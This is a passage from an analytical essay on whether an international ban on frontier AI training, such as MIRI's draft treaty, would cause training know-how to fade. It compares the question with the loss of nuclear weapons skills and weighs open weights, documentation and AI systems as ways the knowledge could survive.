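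Earlier research had estimated that better methods reduced the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how much each method contributed by removing modern improvements from a small model one at a time. Most reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

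The researchers then compared methods at different scales and could account for a 3,360-fold gain. Two innovations produced 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. The first was the transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM and is used in nearly all current language models. The second was a better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more data. Both help more as computation increases.

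Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and DeepMind published a better rule for balancing model size and training data in 2022. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, most of the progress they could explain came from ideas that fit in a research paper, and the many small tricks that staff might carry in their heads contributed much less. However, they extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million parameters. They also left out improvements in data, which companies are especially secretive about, because the estimates were too uncertain.

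Teams can also gain know-how by running experiments, so a team with more chips can relearn a lost skill faster. Epoch AI notes that most of the computing budget at AI laboratories goes to experiments rather than final training runs. This is true even of MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which can read everything the frontier companies publish and study their models. Their experiments are a rough measure of what they still have to find out for themselves.

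### Comparison with nuclear weapons

A loss of know-how tends to last when few people have the skill and trials are slow and expensive. AI training is much less vulnerable than weapons design on both counts.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioners | Some 50 to 70 good American designers in the late 1980s | Probably thousands, in many companies and several countries |
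| Cost and speed of a trial | Years of preparation and scarce material for a first test | Hours or days for a small experiment, months for a large run |
| Exact copying | Parts vary, and staff judge which flaws matter | Code and data copy perfectly |
| Clarity of success | Plain in a nuclear test, doubtful without one | Constant measurement, though some faults stay hidden |
| Small trials as a guide to large ones | Useful, but sometimes badly wrong | Good for the loss, poorer for stability and choice of method |

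Nobody has counted the people who could lead a frontier training run, and they may be far fewer than the thousands who work on such runs. But the wider profession is large, and people can learn it in many places. The *Olmo 3* paper alone lists 67 authors, 30 of them core contributors, from several universities and a non-profit that is not at the frontier. Under Henrich's model of how groups lose skills, a profession this large should be able to keep even difficult ones, as long as its members can practise.

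Beginners can practise pretraining cheaply. In July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reproduced GPT-2, OpenAI's leading model of 2019, in one day on a single rented machine for $672, and published the code. A student who repeats this carries out a small pretraining run from beginning to end. Nobody can learn weapons design that way. Frontier runs cost far more, so few people have experience at that scale.

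A training program can be copied perfectly, which removes the problem of flawed parts that kept Livermore's designers busy. The copies may still behave differently on different machines, and Marin had to change its batch size when its supply of chips changed.

AI developers also get quicker feedback. They can watch the loss fall throughout a run and test saved copies of the model along the way, while American weapons designers have had no nuclear test since 1992. The bug in Hugging Face's run shows that the loss can fall even when something is wrong. The team noticed the bug because it had an earlier model to compare with. A team working after a long hiatus could still compare its model with old models and their published scores.

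Small experiments can predict some results of larger training runs very well. Before training a 129-billion-parameter model, the Marin team announced that it expected a loss of 2.252, and the finished model's loss was slightly lower (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). The run needed about 10²³ arithmetic operations, less than a six-hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, so it doesn't show that predictions work equally well at the frontier.

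Predictions from small models about other matters have failed. Nothing in the training of Marin's smaller model pointed to the loss spikes in the larger one. In 2020, OpenAI researchers proposed the rule for dividing computation that DeepMind corrected in 2022. Their rule was wrong partly because they had used small models. At small scale, the two rules lead to almost equally efficient training, so a team that experimented only with small models could have followed the wrong one for years without noticing. American weapons designers made a similar mistake when they trusted their calculations for the W52 warhead. The AI skills most likely to fade in a hiatus are those that people can practise only on very large clusters, such as keeping a run stable and knowing which results from small models to distrust.

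## Whether a ban on training and publication would let AI know-how fade

A ban on frontier training would shut people out of the very large clusters where they learn the hardest parts of the work. If the ban lasted long enough, those skills might disappear, and anyone who later broke it would have to relearn them. The ban would therefore become easier to enforce over time. But this depends on how much practice the ban still allows and on whether technical progress makes the lost skills unnecessary.

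### The argument applied to AI

MacKenzie and Spinardi made this argument about nuclear weapons. For AI, it has six steps:

1. Frontier training takes some know-how that people gain only by doing the work or by working with those who do it.
2. A long ban on frontier training ends that practice.
3. Limits on publication stop new explicit knowledge from making up for the loss.
4. Researchers move to other jobs and eventually retire, and nobody trains successors.
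5. Anyone who breaks the ban must then relearn part of the work, so the rebuilding time grows.
6. The delay gives governments more time to notice and respond, so the ban becomes easier to keep.

As with nuclear rearmament, the delay helps only if rebuilding then takes longer than detection and response together.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal for such a ban and includes a full draft treaty. It implies parts of this argument but does not rely on it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. MIRI thinks superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, would probably be catastrophic if anyone built it with present methods.

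Scher and colleagues note that few people can do frontier research, and they would restrict what those people may study, teach and publish. They also advise governments to keep tacit knowledge away from "groups of concern". But MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, from May 2026, explains that the agreement mainly controls hardware, in this case chips, because software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. The idea that researchers would forget how to train frontier models therefore extends MacKenzie and Spinardi's reasoning, and the MIRI plan could succeed even if that idea is wrong.

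### What the MIRI agreement would ban and allow

Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. A technical body would administer the limits and could change them unless either country vetoed the change.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, apart from approved exceptions |
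| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | No oversight |
| Further training of existing models with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Running existing models | Allowed, with large groups of chips in monitored data centres |
| Research on better general training methods or better AI chips | Monitored or banned |
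| Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis | Allowed |

The upper limit on training computation is well below what frontier models use. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models exceeded it, and DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about three times the limit. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and because better methods would make models at any given limit more capable.

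The draft also requires owners to move any set of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. A small unmonitored group could therefore practise training but could hardly approach the upper limit.

The article on restricted research covers better methods for training general models, ways to spread training across scattered computers, and improvements in the design or manufacture of AI chips. The technical body would classify each line of research as "controlled", meaning that governments monitor it, or "banned". Countries could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish banned research.

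The article restricts improvements in training methods but does not clearly stop a professor from teaching existing ones. This matters a great deal because people learn tacit knowledge mostly from one another. The technical body would also keep a list of approved techniques, and training runs above 10²² operations could use only those, so researchers would keep practising the old methods. The draft is much better suited to freezing AI know-how at its present level than to making it fade.

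An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Like the later version, it covers improvements, but it is stricter and restricts any improvement to frontier methods that would make AI more capable or more efficient to develop or use.

The agreement would have no end date, but Scher and colleagues want it to last only until the world can build superintelligence safely, which they think might take decades. Before lifting the restrictions, governments might ask for a research field with years of success in alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Governments might also set up a single, internationally monitored project to continue development, which would need people who can train large models. Losing the know-how for good would therefore defeat part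 of the plan.

### The researchers

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They added up the 2,708 contributors named in the announcements or papers for six models, then allowed for companies such as Anthropic that do not publish enough detail. A much smaller group may be essential. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model.

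The pool of possible replacements is far larger. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues think that millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

Each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punishes forbidden work. American and Chinese officials could interview former researchers, monitor their employment and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. Under the earlier draft, officials would also monitor where former researchers are. Researchers who report violations would get legal protection and asylum.

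Scher and colleagues cite a precedent for monitoring employment, the International Science and Technology Center, which was founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work. Its example shows that preventing the spread of know-how can conflict with letting it fade. Scientists who stay in jobs close to their old ones are less likely to sell their expertise, but they also retain it and can pass it on. If a government leaves them to find unrelated work, they forget more, but some may take their skills elsewhere, as happened after South Africa disarmed.

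### Work that would keep the skills alive

Much of the practice that the draft allows would preserve frontier skills. According to MIRI, a group of 16 H100s is about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory, so students could go on training small models without approval. With approval, researchers could train much larger ones. Marin's 129-billion-parameter run took about 10²³ operations, a tenth of the upper limit.

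The limit would, however, stop runs like the one in which Marin had loss spikes. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, which puts both Marin's 32-billion-parameter model and Olmo 3 slightly above 10²⁴ operations. Permitted training would probably preserve most pretraining know-how but give people little experience with problems that, like those spikes, appear only in larger runs.

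The exceptions could fill part of that gap. The technical body may allow runs above 10²⁴ operations for purposes such as self-driving cars and medicine. A team that trains a driving system on thousands of processors has to find faults, recover when a run crashes and notice problems in the data, so it would practise the skills that a ban is most likely to erode.

Running existing models keeps data-centre engineers at work, but it is less useful practice than training new ones because they don't have to make decisions such as whether to restart an unstable training run. The draft would also let inspectors limit the speed of the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. Such a limit would prevent both illegal training and the practice engineers would get from it.

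The chip industry would keep working too. Factories could still make AI chips as long as inspectors tracked the chips, though the coalition could cap annual production. The largest hardware companies employ about 900,000 people. The ban on better designs might end some research careers, but the staff who make existing chips would keep using their skills.

Enforcing a ban would itself require people who understand how to train frontier models, and successors when they retire. Inspectors would have to read a company's training code and recognise a method that is not on the approved list, and the technical body would have to test new models and detect forbidden progress. Stockpile stewardship kept American weapons scientists employed after nuclear testing ended, and enforcing an AI ban could do the same for AI researchers.

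How much practice continues under a ban also depends on its purpose. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks the main reason to slow AI development is to give people time for alignment research on real AI systems. He would prefer that regulators approve each new stage of development once developers have shown it is safe enough. Under such rules, frontier training would slow but never stop, and approved developers would keep their know-how.

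Secret state programmes would be the worst way for the skills to survive. Carlsmith cites the Soviet Union as a warning, because it ran a huge biological weapons programme for years in violation of the treaty against such weapons. A country that secretly kept training AI models would keep its specialists in practice while countries that obeyed the ban lost theirs. This loss of skill would widen the violator's lead and make the other countries slower to catch up if they resumed development.

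### How quickly a profession shrinks

A simple calculation shows how long the loss might take. The figures are invented for illustration and do not come from any study. Suppose that 5,000 specialists can do frontier training when a ban begins, and that nobody replaces them. If they stop being able to do the work at a constant rate λ, the number left after t years is

**N(t) = 5,000·e^(−λt)**

If losses are continuous, the number falls to 500 after ln(10)/λ years, which is about 46 years if λ is 5% a year and about 12 years if it is 20%. The lower rate might describe a profession that people leave mainly by retiring, and the higher rate one whose members quickly change careers and get out of practice.

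Five hundred specialists would still be several times the number of good American weapons designers in the late 1980s. Reducing the number of AI specialists to 50 would take twice as long as reducing it to 500, about 92 years at the lower rate and 23 at the higher. If the essential group has only 150 members, it would fall to 15 in the same 46 or 12 years that it takes to reach 500 specialists, because the time depends only on the proportion lost.

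The calculation is also very sensitive to recruitment. If h new people learn the skill each year, the number of specialists eventually settles at

**h/λ**

A field of 500 specialists that loses 5% of them a year needs only 25 recruits a year to maintain its size, or 100 if it loses 20%. Universities, medical companies, inspectorates and safety laboratories could easily train that many between them, although most of their staff would have no experience of the largest training runs. For the profession to die out, governments would have to hold recruitment close to zero in every country, which the MIRI draft does not propose.

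The number of specialists is only a rough guide to how long rebuilding would take. Someone who has spent ten years in another job may need months to get back into practice, but probably far less time than a beginner. A few veterans could also teach a new team. But judging by Britain's experience after Los Alamos, a few veterans can't have all the knowledge of a large organisation.

### Better algorithms and cheaper chips

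Building AI may become easier even as specialists lose their skills. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If the trend continued while the leading developer paused, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half.

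This affects the ban as well as the race between developers. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁶ operations to train today, a hundred times the draft's limit. The table shows how long better algorithms would take to bring the training requirement under the limit, and how many of the 5,000 specialists would still have their skills then. The slower rate of progress is also invented.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Time until the model fits under the limit | Specialists left at 5% loss a year | Specialists left at 20% loss a year |
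|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | About 4 years | About 4,100 | About 2,200 |
| 1.2-fold | About 25 years | About 1,400 | About 30 |

If algorithms keep improving at the historical rate, the limit on training will fail long before forgetting can help. If they improve more slowly, forgetting has time to matter, but only if people leave the field quickly. The argument that know-how would fade therefore depends on the research ban first working well.

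Progress would probably slow under a ban. The past trend comes from a period when companies hired more researchers and bought more chips every year. Carlsmith expects it to weaken if a pause reduces both the number of people working on AI capabilities and the computing power available for experiments. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two innovations behind most of the progress they could explain help more as computation increases, so researchers limited to small experiments would benefit less from such ideas and might overlook them.

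The two trends also affect each other, because finding better algorithms takes specialists. If they disperse and stop publishing, algorithmic progress should slow too. But Carlsmith warns that AI systems that do AI research could make progress faster than in the past.

An average rate can also hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues point out that the transformer alone reduced the computation needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of ordinary progress. They find such jumps especially concerning because there could be little warning. They also warn of an approach outside deep learning (the family of methods behind today's leading models), which would probably need far less computing power. Such an approach would also make much of the old know-how irrelevant. A team that can train a dangerous model on a few processors doesn't need to know how to run a cluster of 100,000,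 so the loss of that skill would not stop it.

Cheaper chips would shorten the rebuilding time too. If the cost of computing halved every two and a half years, the same training run would cost a sixteenth as much after a decade. The draft therefore restricts hardware research as well. More efficient chips would make a secret data centre easier to hide, because it would use less electricity.

Destroying hardware might delay rebuilding much more reliably than the loss of know-how would. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled the existing chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need ten years or more to build what it needed. They rejected this option to preserve the benefits of existing AI. Their draft agreement relies on inspections instead, and requires any country that withdraws to give a year's notice and surrender its large chip clusters.

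### Earlier attempts to withhold research

Scientists have withheld dangerous research before. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish measurements that might help someone produce a nuclear chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published its results that spring. In 1940 the American physicist Gregory Breit had more success. He arranged for journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee that could ask their authors to delay publication. Many of those papers did not appear until after the war.

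This restraint kept useful results from Germany, but the lack of publications was also a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet effort.

The physicists withheld their papers while expanding their research, so the secrecy protected a growing body of know-how. AI companies also keep research secret while expanding it, though competitors who run their own experiments still catch up within months. Limits on publication can therefore slow the spread of know-how, but it will fade only if people also stop practising.

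After the war, governments turned to legal controls, several of which Scher and colleagues cite as precedents. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, whoever produced it. The law's effect on free speech is still unsettled. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

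Cryptography is a closer parallel, because it too consists largely of mathematics and software. Until 1996 the United States treated cryptographic methods as weapons and restricted their export. Officials have also used a 1951 law to impose hundreds of secrecy orders on patents in the field. Yet academics and companies kept working on cryptography, and it now protects ordinary web pages and bank payments. The controls may have slowed its spread, but legitimate demand kept the skill from disappearing, and AI has even more commercial uses.

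At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists voluntarily agreed on guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms and ruled out some especially dangerous experiments. The rest of the field carried on, so the biologists kept the general skills that those experiments would have needed. The MIRI draft would probably have a similar effect, because it stops certain kinds of AI research and encourages others.

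### Work going underground

Critics of a pause argue that a ban would drive AI research into secret laboratories. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a 2026 forum post, reports a conversation with antra, a contributor to the AI group Anima Labs. Antra thinks regulation would immediately scatter chips across grey and black markets, and that governments could prevent the training of new models for three or four years at most.

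Antra also argues that a ban might create new know-how outside the frontier companies. Small groups now have little incentive to look for better training methods, because everyone expects those companies to find them first. If the companies had to stop, the research would become worthwhile for others.

The post offers no evidence for the three- or four-year limit, and its author describes the conversation as casual and not especially rigorous. But the concern about grey markets has some support. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. By their figures, a thousand of these chips could reach 10²⁴ operations in under 12 days, so a hidden team with that many could practise repeatedly. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether inspectors could find a cluster of that size.

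Scher and colleagues reply that most researchers want to obey the law and have a normal career, so even an imperfect ban would deprive illegal projects of staff. They expect intelligence agencies to notice large projects, but admit that a few people with ordinary hardware might escape detection. Secrecy would also slow such a group, because it could not recruit openly or ask outsiders for advice. In the Soviet anthrax programme, such restrictions badly hindered the passing on of skills.

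Carlsmith is fairly confident that a determined government could enforce a ban within its own borders, but much less confident that it could check for secret research in a rival country. Algorithmic research doesn't require large, conspicuous buildings, and the surveillance needed to rule it out worldwide would itself be frightening. Carlsmith concludes that an international ban on large-scale computing could probably hold for a few years and perhaps a fair amount longer, but that the difficulty of restricting algorithms might make a ban lasting decades unworkable.

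If Carlsmith is right, the ban would probably end before much know-how had faded. Forgetting would do little to reinforce the ban in its early years, when it would need the most help.

The inspections could even spread know-how. Developers would have to give inspectors their training code and access to their data, and the technical body would share information about the training runs with both the United States and China. Carlsmith expects governments to assume that any secrets they reveal this way will reach a rival's illegal projects. Inspectors would learn mostly explicit knowledge from the code, but those who watched many runs and questioned the staff might also pick up some of their judgement.

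### Safety research and a later restart

A ban could also erode the skills that make AI safer. Alignment researchers train models, study how their behaviour changes and test them for hidden faults. Much of this is the same work that makes models more capable. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests, for example, is a form of post-training. A government therefore cannot easily let the skills for making models more capable fade while preserving those for making them safer.

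The MIRI draft allows some safety research. People could study existing models and give them limited further training, and the technical body could approve larger runs for safety tests. But researchers could not learn from new frontier models. Carlsmith considers such learning extremely worthwhile, and disagrees with campaigners who would give up technical safety work to focus on a ban.

People who doubt that today's researchers can solve alignment have less reason to worry about losing AI know-how. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, suggests using the time a ban provides to increase human intelligence, so that more capable people can work on the problem later. Carlsmith expects most biological methods of doing this to take more than ten years. By then, the new researchers might have few colleagues who had trained a frontier model.

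A restart after a long ban could also be more dangerous than continuous development. Carlsmith mentions the risk of an "overhang", where possible improvements build up during a pause and then arrive faster than society can adapt. Lost know-how could make this worse, because a new team might have better algorithms and cheaper chips than its predecessors but lack their experience of large training runs going wrong. It might then trust its calculations too much, as American weapons designers did during the first pause in testing.

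To avoid a long pause followed by a race, Carlsmith proposes that regulators relax the restrictions one stage at a time, so that developers can learn from each new model before building a more powerful one. Antra doubts that politics would allow this, and thinks a government would find a pause virtually impossible to lift. But the ban could collapse without any decision to lift it, for example if a country withdrew or someone discovered a secret project. Governments might then have to resume development at short notice.

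To prepare for that, they could keep a small public laboratory that trains large models under supervision and teaches new staff. This would make a restart safer but would also keep the know-how from fading.

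## Whether documents, open weights and AI systems keep the know-how alive

If a ban ended all frontier training and the last specialists died, later builders would still have whatever those specialists left behind. MacKenzie and Spinardi assume that surviving records and parts cannot replace the people who knew how to use them. That assumption is harder to defend for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI researchers would leave papers, training code, trained models that anyone can download, and AI systems that can already do some of the researchers' work.

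### Papers and code

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), the company published the trained parameters, or weights, with a technical report and key infrastructure it had used for training.

Other developers can copy many design ideas from publications like these. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its result to a running total that passes to the next layer. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains that Moonshot's model instead adjusts how much it draws on the outputs of earlier blocks of layers. In Moonshot's experiments, a model with this change matched an ordinary one with 20% less training computation. According to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Moonshot built the model by scaling up known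 methods, with far fewer resources than its American rivals.

Moonshot's staff were practising researchers, however, and even practising researchers struggle to reproduce a result from a paper alone. In 2025 OpenAI published PaperBench, which tests how well AI systems can reproduce recent machine-learning papers without the original code. For comparison, OpenAI also asked people with doctorates in the field to try three of the papers. After 48 hours of work, their best attempts earned 41% of the available marks. They would presumably have got further with more time, but a team starting after a long hiatus would have less experience than they did.

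Code leaves out much less than a paper does, but programmers write it for particular machines. FlashAttention, for example, is a widely used program for the step in which a transformer relates the words of a text to one another. Its second version, from 2023, used only about 35% of the capacity of Nvidia's H100 chip, which was then new. In 2024 specialists rewrote the program to use the chip's features and raised this to as much as 75%. Someone who runs old code on unfamiliar chips may therefore waste much of the chips' capacity until people relearn how to adapt it. Inefficient code still runs, so this loss makes training slower and more expensive, whereas the makers of Fogbank could not get a usable product at all.

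The records are probably weakest for the chips themselves. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Academia x Industry*, warn that every chip-design organisation depends on expertise that exists only in its engineers' heads, such as the reasons for an exception to a timing rule. They also note that programmers have put billions of lines of software in public archives, while companies keep chip designs behind confidentiality agreements. They think much of this knowledge would be lost for good if a chip company disappeared. They work at Meta and two universities, and are describing their profession's experience and have not measured a loss. If they are right, a long halt in chip-making would do more lasting damage to AI know-how than a halt in training. The MIRI draft agreement would avoid that damage because it would let chip factories keep working.

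### Using a model and knowing how to make one

Someone who has a model's weights has a working model but no instructions for making another. The weights show the design, including the number of layers and whether the developers used stabilising measures such as QK-Norm, much as a surviving F-1 engine shows the pattern of its baffles. The weights do not contain the training data, the failed experiments or the reasons for the developers' decisions.

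For many purposes, losing the skill of training frontier models wouldn't matter, because someone who wants to do what an existing open-weight model can already do needs only the file and enough chips. At the beginning of December 2026, the strongest open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The programmer Simon Willison reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53 each. No open-weight model had come so close to the top before. The closed Claude Fable 5.2 has since come out, but the gap is small enough that open-weight models would preserve nearly all of today's capabilities.

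Owners can also change a model without repeating its pretraining by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on examples of what they want. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about 2 × 10²⁰ operations. Pretraining the same model on 6 trillion tokens would take about 6,000 times as many. Sixteen H100 chips, the most that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored, could do the fine-tuning in less than a day.

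Further training can add substantial new abilities to an existing model. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by applying reinforcement learning to its already pretrained model V3. It put the computing cost of this step at about $294,000, compared with roughly $5.6 million for V3. A group that inherited a good base model could therefore skip pretraining, where the ban would have left people most out of practice. It would still need to learn how to choose tasks and settings for reinforcement learning, but it could do so through fairly cheap trials.

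Distillation can help a group train a new model from scratch. The group can use an old model to write training examples, remove bad data and grade the results, which replaces some of the judgement that the original developers put into their data. The group would still have to keep a large cluster running and recover from loss spikes. Open weights therefore preserve almost all of the capability of existing models and much of the ability to improve them, but much less of the skill needed to pretrain a model larger than any trained before.

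### A hidden warhead and a hidden file

A country that hid nuclear warheads during disarmament would have to look after them. MacKenzie pointed out in the London Review of Books that sophisticated warheads need tritium, a radioactive gas that strengthens the explosion. Half of any quantity of tritium decays in a little over twelve years, so the fraction left after t years is

**2^(−t/12.3)**

About 32% of a weapon's tritium is left after 20 years, the time MacKenzie thought a disarmament agreement would take to carry out. Tritium decays into helium-3, which absorbs neutrons and weakens the weapon further. If the second stage of a hydrogen bomb then failed to ignite, the explosion could have less than 1% of its intended force. Anyone cheating on the agreement would need fresh tritium, which comes from reactors that inspectors can watch. Crude bombs don't need tritium, but early designs relied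 on polonium, which decays much faster.

A stored model does not weaken in this way. Its parameters are numbers, and a copy of a copy is as good as the original. Disks fail, but the owner can move the file to a new one every few years. The number of copies matters as well. If each of n copies independently has a probability s of surviving a campaign to destroy them, the probability that at least one survives is

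**1 − (1 − s)^n**

If each of a hundred copies had only a 5% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survived would be more than 99%. These figures are invented, and a single police operation might find many copies at once, but the true number of copies is far higher than a hundred. Xinhua reports more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open-weight language models. Many must be repeated downloads by the same companies and automatic systems, and many are of small models, so there are far fewer separate copies of the strongest models.

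A stored model is useless without chips to run it. Compressed to four bits per parameter, a common practice, Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes and fit on an ordinary portable drive. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding all the weights there takes 18 chips, slightly more than the 16 that the MIRI draft would allow outside monitored buildings. An owner with fewer chips could use a smaller model, or run this one more slowly by keeping some of the weights in slower memory.

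Serving a model to many people takes far more computing power. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers in July 2026, three days after unveiling Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Releasing the weights let other organisations run the model on their own machines.

| | Hidden warhead | Hidden model file |
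|---|---|---|
| Change over 20 years | About two-thirds of the tritium decays, and other parts corrode | None, if someone renews the copies |
| Making another copy | Needs nuclear material and a factory | Takes hours and costs almost nothing |
| What it needs in order to work | Maintenance, fresh tritium and a means of delivery | Chips, electricity and compatible software |
| Checking that it works | Difficult without a nuclear test | Run it and ask it questions |
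| What inspectors can look for | Radioactive material, reactors and specialist staff | Large groups of chips, but hardly the file itself |

Chips wear out too, and a country cut off from new ones would eventually become unable to run large models. But chips have many legal uses, and as long as somebody still makes them, a hidden model file probably remains usable for much longer than a hidden warhead. Moving old software to a new type of chip takes some skill, though far less than training the model did.

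### AI systems that do AI research

MacKenzie wrote that tacit knowledge "dies with its possessor" unless people pass it on in person. AI systems may be the first exception. A language model learns most of its abilities from examples, without anyone writing down rules for them. People can't read these abilities off the model's parameters, but anyone with the parameter file can copy them all.

Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it, meaning that a system follows a rule that nobody has explicitly written into it but that causes its behaviour. Budding cites an experiment in which researchers altered a model's parameters so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model then mentioned passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there, which suggests that the researchers had changed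 something more general than a single sentence. Davies's definition differs from those of Polanyi and Collins, but an ability that survives and still works is enough to prevent uninvention, whether or not it counts as tacit knowledge.

People can test how much of an AI researcher's ability a stored model would preserve. In November 2024 the evaluation group METR published RE-Bench, which compared AI systems with 61 human experts on seven research-engineering problems, such as making a training program faster. With two hours per problem, the best AI systems scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the AI systems. The AI systems could try many ideas quickly but gained less from extra time. In PaperBench, which tests whether AI systems can replicate AI research papers, the best system in April 2025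 earned 21% of the marks across all twenty papers.

AI has also contributed to frontier training. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaEvolve system had sped up one of the basic calculations used in training Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. The saving is small, but finding it took the kind of specialist, chip-specific work that a team without AI help would have to relearn after a hiatus. Models have improved greatly since these tests, so a model saved today could do more than the results show.

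A stored model is an imperfect substitute for a retired expert who can return to work at any time. Its knowledge stops at the date of its training, so it would have to work out how to use chips developed later. Its training data probably included little of the companies' private records of their largest runs, unless the companies added them. But its owner can run many copies, let them experiment and keep whatever they learn. In Henrich's model of lost skills, a skill needs a minimum number of learners because people copy each other inaccurately. Files can be copied without errors, so this cause of decline does not apply to a stored model.

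### Whether AI can teach the skill to people

A stored model could also help by teaching human beginners. The best-known evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), a study of 5,172 customer support agents at a large software company as it gradually introduced an AI assistant. The assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, followed the agents' written chats with customers and suggested replies. With it, agents solved 15% more problems per hour on average, and less skilled agents solved 30% more. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it.

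*Generative AI at Work* also found that less skilled agents began to write more like the best ones. An earlier abstract of the paper suggests that the system was spreading the "potentially tacit knowledge" of abler workers. Agents also seem to have learned something, since they remained more productive than before even when the software was down. The most skilled agents, however, gained little speed, and the quality of their work fell slightly. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba, weaker agents again improved, but customers rated the best fifth of agents lower than before.

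A once common argument, made in Brookings' *Why gen AI can’t fully replace us (for now)*, is that AI cannot learn or use tacit knowledge until someone puts it into words. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this claim in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 320 short conversations between a mathematics tutor and a child who had made a mistake, each with one reply by a novice and another by an expert. They asked the model to work out how the experts were thinking and write it down as a series of steps, then compared the result with a three-step guide that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing expert tutors.

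Cho and colleagues then had inexperienced people answer pupils' mistakes with one of the two guides or without a guide. On a ten-point scale, people without a guide scored an average of 0.84 points below the experts. The gap shrank to 0.43 points with the guide from the interviews and disappeared with the model's guide. A guide that the model wrote without seeing the conversations worked no better than the one from the interviews, so the improvement came from the record of what experts had done.

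This result could matter a great deal for uninvention because it suggests that people may be able to recover some unwritten skill from records of experts at work, even if the experts never explained it and are no longer alive. AI companies keep many such records, including every change to their code and discussions of what went wrong. But the experiment was modest. The model's guide helped people write more caring replies, but their replies were not significantly more useful than those written with the interview guide. GPT-4o itself scored the replies, although its ratings were checked against those of experienced tutors. Writing a two-sentence reply to a child is also much simpler than deciding whether to restart a training run that costs millions of dollars.

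The evidence is less favourable for hands-on laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with almost no laboratory experience work alone for eight weeks on tasks related to producing a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

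The trial could have missed a benefit from AI. So few people succeeded in either group that the researchers would probably not have detected even a doubling of the odds. People with AI got further through the intermediate steps, and the researchers' best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample sterile.

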